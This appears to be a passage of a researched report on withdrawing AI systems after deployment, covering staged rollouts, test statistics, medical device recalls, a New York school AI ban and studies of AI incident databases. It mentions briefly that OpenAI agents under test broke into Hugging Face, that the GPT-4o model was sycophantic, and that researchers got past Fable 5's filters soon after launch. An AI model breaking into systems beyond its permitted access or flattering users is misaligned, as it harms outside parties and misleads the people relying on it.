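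Frimpong's best-documented example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag potentially fraudulent benefit applications. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately singled out families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt. Youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. Frimpong, citing Amnesty International, describes these removals as a secondary result of the families' financial and administrative troubles.

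The cabinet resigned in January 2021, more than a year after the authority had stopped using the algorithm. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Switching off the algorithm had stopped new flags, but it had not cleared existing debts, and the state still had to identify and compensate the families.

The case is strong evidence that harm can outlast a withdrawal, but weaker evidence about what the algorithm caused, because the inquiry criticised the conduct of the whole agency, and officials decided how to treat a flagged family and how much money to demand back. A fraud team with no algorithm could have ruined people in the same way. Frimpong's term covers both damage that was complete before the withdrawal, such as a bankruptcy, and damage that continues to spread, such as a false fraud label that another office later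 relies on. An organisation has to compensate people for the completed damage, but it can still prevent some of the continuing damage.

Frimpong's other example, an experimental hiring tool at Amazon, shows how little outsiders usually learn about such cases. Amazon developed the tool between 2014 and 2017, and it learned from past hiring to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project when it could not reliably correct the bias, although a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations, which may have shaped their habits. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has independently verified any such effect and Amazon has published no postmortem.

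### A protocol for shutting a system down

Frimpong proposes a thirteen-step protocol, with documents an auditor could ask for at each step. The organisation first writes down why it is withdrawing the system and has someone sign the decision. It then preserves the system's outputs, decision logs and data, records what staff used the system for, and reviews incidents and near misses. Next, it checks for the remnants in the table, for example by comparing its operating procedures from before and after the withdrawal. Finally, it keeps an appeal process open, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, carries out the repairs, informs the public and records the lessons for future purchases.

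A company has to preserve the records early, because it may lose them when it shuts down its servers or ends a supplier's contract. Preserving them can also conflict with deleting the model and its data, which protects people from further use of the data but may destroy the evidence they need to challenge an old decision. A sensible compromise would be to disable the system at once and keep a sealed copy of the records until the appeals are over.

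Frimpong has not tested the proposed protocol on a real withdrawal and leaves validating its indicators to future research. The protocol sets no standard for how much contamination in the records is acceptable or how long an appeals channel should stay open. Its thirteen steps would be excessive for something like a photo tool that lasted a week, so Frimpong aims it mainly at areas such as hiring, credit and public services.

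Frimpong recognises that few organisations are likely to adopt the protocol voluntarily. A company that follows it has to document its own failure and name a responsible officer, which produces evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Competitors who keep quiet avoid that risk. Frimpong therefore wants large buyers and regulators to require the protocol in contracts and licences, and wants some legal protection for honest reporting, as in aviation. That protection would need limits, because keeping the records out of court altogether would make reports more candid but could leave people like the Dutch families without the proof they need for compensation.

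### GPT-4o and the harm of losing a product

Withdrawing a product can also harm the people who use it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. Altman wrote on X that suddenly taking away models people depended on in their work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

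OpenAI brought GPT-4o back without a fix because users had complained about losing the model, not about a new fault in it. Restoring it relieved their distress but gave them back a model that was more sycophantic than GPT-5.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates the demand, because most people use ChatGPT for free and only paying users could choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people.

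Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied the August protest by analysing 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign. Some people objected because they had built their work around GPT-4o, and others because they had become attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The study explains why some people were upset, but it doesn't show how many were or whether the loss did them lasting harm, because people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

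Users' distress at losing a chatbot is a weak argument for keeping it forever, since the most distressed users may also be the ones most at risk from using it, but it does justify withdrawing the chatbot gradually when the danger allows. A company can announce a date months ahead, let users save their conversations and temporarily run the old and new models side by side. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, no emergency required it to remove the older model the same day.

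## Withdrawal compared with review before release

A company that catches a fault before release has no records to correct and nobody to compensate. But testers never catch everything, so every company has to decide how much to rely on review and how much on its ability to withdraw a product that turns out badly. The two compare as follows:

| | Review before release | Withdrawal after release |
|---|---|---|
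| What it can detect | Faults that testers think to look for and that occur often enough to appear in a test | Rare faults and unexpected uses, if someone notices and reports them |
| Who bears the risk | Mostly the company, which pays for the tests and the delay | Users, and sometimes people who never chose the product |
| Speed | Delays every release, including the harmless ones | No delay at first; once a fault appears, stopping can take minutes or years |
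| Cost | Fairly predictable | Low if nothing goes wrong; otherwise it grows with the number of users and of products that depend on the system |
| Reversing the harm | Little to reverse if the review catches the fault | Prevents new cases but doesn't repair old ones |

Delaying a product also harms people if it would have helped them, as a good diagnostic tool would. Testing can harm outsiders too, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face.

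A review protects users only if a bad result can stop the release. Ee and colleagues also found that the July 2023 voluntary commitments lacked a review mechanism tied to the results of risk assessments. Without one, a company can test a model, find a danger and release it anyway.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no harmful answer. The chatbot may still give harmful answers, only too rarely for this test to show them. If each conversation has a chance p of going wrong, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

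(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3 failures in 10,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could therefore have anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day and still be consistent with the test results. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million clean tests.

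Even this limit is too optimistic if the tests are not independent or do not resemble real use. If staff write 100 questions and reword each one 100 times, the 10,000 results may be worth little more than 100 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.03% towards 3%. Test conversations may also differ from real ones, because real users may talk to a chatbot for months and attackers look for its weak spots.

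Finally, it assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports "zero events", readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If testers miss half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so no number of clean results on its other tests could have ruled out sycophancy.

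Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring risk on a finer scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to draw a harmful answer, instead of recording one answer as a pass or a fail as an ordinary test would. A model that refuses a question 999 times in 1,000 will almost always pass an ordinary test on it, but on a busy service someone will eventually get a harmful answer. The researchers extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions in a small set to the riskiest question in a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. A company can use such forecasts to spot problems that its test has not yet shown, though an error of a factor of ten could mean 1,000 failures where the company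 expected 100.

The forecasts still depend on test questions that resemble real ones, and the simulated attackers in the misuse tests didn't learn from the model's refusals, as real attackers do. Anthropic says the government approved Fable 5 before its release, but Amazon's researchers found a way past its filters within two days of the launch.

### How much harm a staged rollout prevents

A staged rollout lies between review and withdrawal. How much harm it prevents depends on how quickly the company can notice a fault and stop the rollout.

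Suppose a new version of the same service, which handles 100 million conversations a day, causes harm in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a one in ten chance of revealing the fault. Suppose also that users report 1% of the harmful conversations, that ten reports set off an alarm, and that staff then need two days to stop the version.

| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% of users |
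|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Days until the alarm | 1 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations before the alarm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful conversations while staff stop the version | 2,000 | 20 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,020 |

The smaller release does nothing to reduce the harm before the alarm. If users report one harmful conversation in a hundred, ten reports take about 1,000 harmful conversations, whether these happen in a day or over three months. The benefit comes afterwards, because far fewer people are using the faulty version while staff stop it. In general:

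total harm ≈ (reports needed ÷ share reported) + (harmful conversations per day × days to stop)

A staged rollout reduces only the second part of this sum, while better monitoring reduces the first. If software flagged half of all harmful conversations, the alarm would sound after about 20 of them, and the total would be 2,020 for a full release and 40 for a release to 1% of users. A company that used only one of these measures would still have more than a thousand harmful conversations.

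Few companies would keep a new version at 1% for 100 days. Apple's App Store, for instance, offers developers a seven-day phased release. If the company in the example held its version at 1% for a week, about 70 conversations would be harmful, and there would be an even chance that nobody reported any of them. If nobody did, the company would release the version to everyone, the alarm would sound about a day later, and the total would again be roughly 3,000. So a first week without reports is weak evidence that a version has no rare faults.

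A short first stage works much better against common faults. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a release to 1% of users would set off the alarm after a day, and about 3,000 harmful conversations would take place in total before staff stopped the version. A full release would set off the alarm within 15 minutes, but about 200,000 more harmful conversations would take place before staff stopped it.

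These figures are averages. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone would often move the number of harmful conversations before the tenth report to 700 or 1,300. The assumptions can also fail in ways that matter more:

- If the company picked the early users itself, the fault may not appear among them.
- Reports may come late or never. Someone whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may be the last person to complain.
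- People also complain about things that are not the new version's fault. On a service of this size, ten reports could easily disappear among thousands of others. A random first stage helps here, because the company can compare complaints from users of the new version with complaints from users of the old one.
- The harm may spread beyond the user. One person with access to an image generator can show a fake satellite picture to millions of people who never had access.

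Some companies let software run the rollout. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that can start with about 1% of users, monitors the results continuously, and expands, holds or reverts the release. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) adds a budget for harm. The company decides in advance how much total damage it will accept and the highest acceptable chance of exceeding that amount. At each stage, an algorithm compares users of the new version with users of the old one, estimates how much of the budget is left, and picks the largest group that keeps the risk within the limit. If the budget is used up, nobody gets the new version. The aim is partly to avoid going too slowly, since delaying a useful feature has drawbacks too.

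Such a budget protects people only from harm that the company counts. Li and colleagues write about avoiding a large "negative business impact", and the 2019 system tracks how much people use an app and whether it runs properly. Software that relied on such measures would probably have sped up the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine is one of the few fields with enough records to compare review before release with what happened later. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) pathway of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't have to test it on patients first. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may itself lack good clinical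 evidence, so the same gap in evidence can pass from one generation of products to the next.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database as of November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

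Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that an earlier study had reported for 510(k) devices in general. This is a share of recalls rather than devices, and a few devices had many recalls. Of all the devices, 96.6% had no recall in their first year. The 43.4% figure is probably too high, because a device that the FDA cleared in 2023 had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Lee and colleagues list the short follow-up of newer devices among the study's limitations.

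The recalls were often slow to finish. When the study ended, 108 were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. Withdrawal is a much weaker safeguard for a device in a hospital than for a chatbot that its maker can roll back in a day.

Lee and colleagues also checked the FDA's public summaries for evidence that the manufacturer had validated each device clinically, either in a trial or on existing patient data. Devices without such evidence had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The estimate is adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty.

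Clinical validation might well have prevented some of these recalls, but the study can't establish that it would have. Manufacturers may have done tests that the public summaries don't mention. A recall also depends on someone finding the fault and reporting it, so a careful company may have more recalls than a careless one. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, which could mean that they rushed products to market, or that they sold more units and had more staff looking into complaints.

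Hardware is another possible explanation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from approval onwards. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Products with hardware have more parts that can break. If their makers also publish fewer clinical studies, devices without studies will have more recalls even if the studies make no difference. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this.

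The link between recalls and the lack of a clinical performance study became weaker when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices. In the raw figures, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjustment, the estimated risk of a recall within a year, for a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost completely, partly because the analysis included only 43 recalled devices.

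Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because they also controlled for problems that users and manufacturers reported after a device went on sale. If poor testing causes such problems and the problems cause recalls, controlling for them hides part of poor testing's effect on recalls. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing before release reduces recalls, but they don't show by how much.

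### New York City's second review

On 2 September 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced that New York City's public schools would drop more than 38 programs they had previously allowed, or disable the AI in them. Many people learned the details only in October, when Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the list after more than a month of requests. The city also began a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

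The programs failed to meet new standards, but the city did not accuse each of them of having harmed someone. This kind of review normally comes before release, but hundreds of schools were already using the products. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mamdani said that no study had convinced him that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. The city thus asked for evidence of benefit, whereas most withdrawals start from evidence of harm. That standard is demanding but reasonable for young children, who can go back to learning from teachers and books.

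The city already had a review before the ban. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains that staff must approve every tool before students use it, but that the process covers only data privacy and security. According to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*, officials conceded in March 2026 that the process did not evaluate algorithmic bias or classroom effectiveness. The new review adds ethics and evidence that a product helps students learn. A product could therefore pass the first review and fail the second without either result being wrong, so a passing result is hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewers examined.

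Asking the extra questions late left schools with about a week's notice before classes began. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that principals and teachers would have to help make sure that students' software was free of chatbots and other AI. The city allowed products to stay if the supplier could switch off their AI, and said it would remove the rest. But Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford University, told Education Week (2026) that turning off generative AI for entire schools like a light switch is very difficult and perhaps impossible, and companies keep building it into more products.

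The list caused confusion. It included widely used reading and maths curricula, and a chatbot that the city's Education Department had developed. Several companies told Chalkbeat that their products did not use the kind of AI the policy prohibits and that they didn't know why the city had listed them. A few others had already switched off their AI features and had permission to continue. If the companies are right, the city could have found these mistakes by consulting them before the announcement, since no emergency forced it to act that week.

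A fuller review before purchase would have prevented much of this disruption, but probably not all of it, because suppliers can add AI to a product that a school approved years ago. The school therefore has to review the product again when it changes.

For high schools, the city chose something closer to a staged rollout. Up to 50,000 students can use five approved programs under a teacher's supervision, and in April 2027 an advisory group will recommend what to do next. Schools have to apply to take part, so the pilots may attract teachers who are unusually keen on AI. Good results in the pilots would not show that the programs work equally well elsewhere.

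### Whether easy rollback makes companies careless

If a company can undo a release within a day, it has less reason to look for faults beforehand. It can save money on testing, release the product sooner and let users find the problems, but users then bear most of the harm. Google's removal of Google Earth's image tool after a day is consistent with this, although a single case can't show that Google would have tested more if removal had been harder. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure for faster launches might explain why public companies had so many recalls, but they present this as a question for further research.

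Rollback replaces some testing, and sometimes it should. A photo filter that might make faces look slightly orange does not need a year of trials. But problems arise when a company treats a release as harmless because it can be rolled back. In the rollout example, more than a thousand conversations went wrong even though the company released the version to only 1% of users and stopped it two days after the alarm.

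Making rollback harder would be a poor remedy for skipped tests. Medical devices are hard to withdraw, and some recalls have stayed open for years, yet many manufacturers sell devices without published clinical validation. A company that expects a difficult withdrawal also has a stronger motive to deny the fault and keep selling. It would be better to keep rollback easy and make the company pay for more of the harm, through compensation or fines, so that it saves less by skipping tests.

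Another option is to limit how long a product can stay on the market without good evidence. Tinglong Dai, who worked on the recall study with Lee, said in a press release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that regulators should either require proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". A device usually stays on sale until someone demonstrates a problem, but an expiring approval would require the manufacturer to produce evidence or stop selling it. Expiring approvals would still expose the first patients to a poorly tested device, so they suit products whose early failures are rare or mild.

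### Irreversible harm

Relying on withdrawal is much harder to justify when nobody can repair the harm. Pulling a diagnostic device from hospitals doesn't help a patient whose cancer it has already missed. Jones and colleagues note that for high-stakes risks, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". A company that waits for ten reports of such a failure before withdrawing its product acts too late.

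But many irreversible harms happen to one person at a time, so a withdrawal still protects the next person. In the example of the full release, 2,000 of the 3,000 harmful conversations took place after the alarm. A company that could stop the version within an hour would prevent nearly all of those 2,000, even if no one could undo the harm from the first 1,000. Withdrawal alone is not enough when even the first few failures would be intolerable, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

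Review alone is not enough in those cases either. If 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with such a weapon, and the company wants at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, each attempt must have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. By the rule of three, the company would need 300,000 tests without a failure to show this, and the tests would have to resemble what real attackers will do, including tricks that nobody has invented yet. No realistic amount of testing can provide this assurance, so the company has to reduce the number of people who can try, as Anthropic did by giving Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, remove the capability, or keep the model internal.

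Several safeguards help if they don't all fail for the same reason. Ee and colleagues describe an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective. Only the last, a simple switch, prevented an explosion.

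If review before release and monitoring after it each catch 90% of dangerous faults and fail independently, only 1% of the faults get past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, up to 10% can.

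## How often harmful AI systems are withdrawn, and who notices first

Some faults get past both review and monitoring. In four studies of reported AI incidents, the share followed by a withdrawal ranged from about 4% to 57%.

The incidents come from three databases of news reports. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, and volunteers maintain the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers other algorithms and automation. The largest, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, gathers reports in near real time.

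### What each study counted

For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues studied 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC. They identified ten kinds of response by analysing 200 of the incidents, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo look for each kind in the summaries and linked articles of all 1,060. The responsible party made a public statement in 541 incidents (51%). Someone removed content or recalled a product in 121 (11.4%), changed the system's design in 112 (10.6%) and paid compensation in 65 (6.1%). Permanent or long-term discontinuation was the rarest response, with 47 incidents (4.4%). A public statement counted even if it admitted nothing, as when Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash.

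The 4.4% figure is uncertain. The researchers checked the model's answers on discontinuation against human judgement in only 20 incidents, 10 of which had no discontinuation, and the model was right in 17. Because discontinuations are rare, even a low rate of false positives could account for much of the total. If the model wrongly reported a discontinuation in 2% of the incidents that had none, that would produce about 20 of the 47. Ten examples are too few to rule out that error rate. The model may also have missed some real discontinuations.

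Popchanovska and colleagues used 9,705 entries from all three databases. For each entry, they took the first linked article and had GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, list the responses described in the article and sort them into categories. They set aside 2,803 entries in which the model found no response, and lost nine more to a formatting error. Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the remaining 6,893 entries included a corrective or restrictive action, such as disabling a feature, suspending a service or halting it in one country.

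The model had the names of the categories but not their definitions, and it both recorded restrictions wrongly and missed real ones. In one case, ChatGPT had falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The model recorded a restriction there because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool. It recorded no restriction for CNET, a technology news site whose owner had paused AI-written articles. It also counted OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks, although that barely counts as a withdrawal.

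In *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined whether anything had stopped the AI system in incidents from the AI Incident Database. Perez took 1,400 incidents and removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded the incidents without seeing each other's answers. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%). If the contested cases had all been coded the other way, the figure would have been about 86%.

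The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents. Because most incidents had no stop, two careless coders who usually answered "none" would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Perez resolved the disagreements with rules set in advance and personally decided those about autonomous systems or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

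Perez's rules don't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop. Perez did record a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian. Both companies acted after the injury, so the rule seems hard to apply consistently.

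The highest figure, 57.5%, comes from *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). The paper also starts from the AI Incident Database. Its first round of screening left 1,123 incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removing malicious misuse, pure misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes left 480. Software then searched the reports for keywords linked to nine provisions in EU law and a voluntary American framework. It identified withdrawals by words about recall, suspension and shutdown, and the paper counts 276 of the 480 incidents as involving one. It describes these withdrawals as largely reactive.

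| Study | Incidents | Who or what did the coding | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 from AIAAIC | One language model | Permanent or long-term discontinuation | 4.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | The same 1,060 | One language model | Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 from three databases, all with a reported response | One language model | Any restriction on a system's features or use | 19.5–25.2% |
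| Perez | 1,213 from the AI Incident Database | Two language models, with Perez settling disputes | An interruption of the system, by anyone | About 20% |
| Mumtaz and colleagues | 480 from the AI Incident Database, without misuse or misinformation | Keyword search | Recall, suspension or removal | 57.5% |

### Why the figures differ so much

The choice of database explains little. Perez and Mumtaz and colleagues used the same one and got 20% and 57.5%.

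Definitions explain most of the low figures. Xiao and colleagues would not count the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 as a discontinuation, because it was neither permanent nor long. Their other category, removal and recall, includes actions that don't withdraw a system, such as deleting images of Australian children from training data. An incident can fall into both categories, so between 121 and 168 of the 1,060 incidents (11% to 16%) fall into at least one. Popchanovska and colleagues class removals from app stores as market restrictions, so Apple's removal of Talkie would not count towards their 19.5% to 25.2%.

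Filtering explains much of the high figure. If a scammer makes a deepfake with a popular image generator, nobody is likely to withdraw the generator, so leaving out such cases raises the share of incidents with a withdrawal. If none of the 643 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues removed after the first screening involved a withdrawal, the share would be 276 out of all 1,123 incidents, or 25%, which is close to Perez's 20%. That is the most that filtering could explain, and some of the removed incidents probably did involve a withdrawal.

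Popchanovska and colleagues also excluded entries with no reported response. Including all of those entries lowers the share with a restriction to between 14% and 18%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because some of the excluded entries did not describe an actual incident or had an article that the software couldn't read.

Keyword searches probably add to the gap. The word "suspended" might refer to an employee, and "recall" might appear in an article about a company that refused to recall anything. A language model can usually classify these cases correctly, though the Apple example shows that it can still attach a real suspension to the wrong product. Mumtaz and colleagues leave comparing their coding with expert judgement to future research, so nobody knows how many of the 276 are false positives.

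All four studies also depend on what journalists reported, which can make withdrawals look rarer or more common than they are. Journalists may miss a withdrawal if a company makes it quietly or long after coverage has ended. Popchanovska and colleagues are the most likely to miss late withdrawals because they read only one article per incident. Some of the government algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases ended only after years, which an early article could not have reported. But a sudden withdrawal is itself news, so some incidents may be in the databases only because a company pulled the product.

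All of these figures may also misstate how often harmful systems are withdrawn, because the studies count incidents and one system can cause many. If a chatbot causes fifty reported incidents and its maker withdraws it after the last, researchers may record a withdrawal for only one of the fifty.

### Who stopped the systems, and what was missing when nobody did

Perez gives the most detailed account of who acts. The 241 stops break down as follows:

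| What stopped the system | Stops | Share of all 1,213 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The company or another private organisation withdrew it | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court ordered it | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical mechanism stopped it in real time | 32 | 2.6% |

Agencies and courts together account for 99 stops, more than private organisations made on their own. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite balance for permanent discontinuations, with AI companies involved in 39 of the 47. The two results are compatible because an official order often changes or pauses a system without ending it. For example, Perez counts a 2020 Italian court ruling that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders was discriminatory and had to change.

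Automatic cut-offs come last, but this is weak evidence that they don't work. If a cut-off stops a machine before it hurts anyone, journalists may have nothing to report. The database accepts near misses, but Perez could not tell how many it contains.

Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 (35%), someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632 (65%), a stop was conceivable but something needed for it was missing. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

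Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of those 632 incidents, and technology in the other 126. Authority was missing, for example, in the case of COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and turning it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. Technology was missing in a 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The car's cameras did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, and even a regulator with unlimited powers could not have intervened in time.

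The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on one coding decision. Perez classified deepfakes and other fabricated media spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lack someone with a legal duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. But Perez also notes in the coding guide that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, and giving that more weight would make many of these cases technical gaps instead. The two models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible.

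The pattern reverses for physical harm, where authority was missing in only 13 incidents and technology in 51. It also reverses for systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as self-driving cars, where authority was missing in 5 incidents and technology in 30. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and the numbers are small, but the difference is large and makes sense, because a legal power to stop a robot is of little use in the second before it hits someone.

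Even so, these more autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. Perez can't say whether this is because regulators are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that they are easier to stop. An agency can suspend a robotaxi company's permit, but no single permit covers everything people do with an image generator.

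### Who noticed first

Mumtaz and colleagues analysed 480 incidents, of which organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or plaintiffs revealed the other 456.

External discoveries outnumber internal ones by 19 to 1 in this sample, but the share of failures that AI companies find themselves could be much higher than one in twenty. A company that finds a problem itself can often fix it without telling anyone, so the incident never enters a database. Even if companies found half of all problems, the sample would show the same ratio if problems found by outsiders were 19 times as likely to become public, which is quite plausible. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses many incidents that companies detect and resolve internally.

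The researchers looked for evidence of the continuous monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires of companies that provide high-risk systems. They found at least partial evidence in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents (21 of 24) and in 5.3% of the others (24 of 456). They call this a roughly 17-fold difference in compliance, but "compliance" is a loose term here. The EU adopted the Act only in 2024, after many of the incidents, and the software searched incident records for signs of monitoring without assessing whether anyone had broken the law.

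Much of this gap results from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues scored monitoring using keywords about monitoring and the way the incident came to light. If a company's monitoring detected the problem, that already counted as evidence of monitoring, so it is odd that three of the 24 incidents did not qualify as monitored.

Mumtaz and colleagues correctly report that the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), but a statistical test of this kind doesn't rule out the scoring rule as the cause.

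The gap also appears under a second framework, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8% showed high or moderate alignment with it, against 58.1% of the others. This is better evidence because the framework also covers how an organisation responds, what it discloses and whether it withdraws the system. But it includes monitoring too, so the second result is not independent of the first.

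News coverage could explain part of the remaining gap. A company that announces a problem it found itself will probably mention its monitoring, but a journalist who exposes a failure may not know what monitoring the company does, in which case the software would find no trace of it.

Mumtaz and colleagues also caution that the group of 24 is small, and that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, so monitoring may not be what makes the difference. The small number matters less because, allowing for chance, 21 out of 24 is compatible with a true share of about 69% to 96%, far above 5.3%. The selection problem is more serious, especially for their projection that compliance with the EU rule could rise from below 10% to above 85% if organisations monitored their systems as those behind the 24 incidents did. They warn against reading this projection as a causal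 estimate and present it as a reason to make monitoring a priority, but the scoring rule makes even that use doubtful.

It is still reasonable to believe that internal monitoring helps, as it did with OpenAI's o4-mini rollback. To measure how much it helps, researchers would have to compare outcomes that don't depend on how the harm was detected, such as how long it lasted or how many people it reached.

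### A base rate to use

If withdrawals include suspensions and the removal of single features, a reasonable base rate is 10% to 20% of publicly reported incidents. Three of the studies have figures roughly in this range after adjustments to make them more comparable: 11% to 16% for Xiao and colleagues, 14% to 18% for Popchanovska and colleagues, and 14% to 20% for Perez. These figures do not independently confirm each other, because the databases share many incidents and each study counts slightly different things. For permanent discontinuation, the only direct estimate is about 4%, and the real figure could easily be 2% or 6%.

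The rate is probably higher when the product itself failed than when someone misused it. The 57.5% that Mumtaz and colleagues report suggests this too, but it is too uncertain to use as an estimate without a check on their keywords. For autonomous systems such as robotaxis, Perez's 32% is a better starting point than the general rate.

These figures don't measure the chance that a company will withdraw a particular dangerous product, which also depends on how severe the harm is and how easily the company can restore an earlier version. They also don't measure the share of companies that behave badly, because in many of the incidents without a withdrawal, a correction or a ban on one user may have been the right response.

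There is no comparable base rate for who notices first. The 5% is best treated as a minimum for the share of problems that organisations find themselves, because the databases are least likely to include problems that organisations find and fix quietly.

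## Indicators used to judge governance

Nine indicators, including who or what detected the problem, can help an outsider judge an organisation's oversight from a product withdrawal. An organisation can improve its result on any of them without making its product safer.

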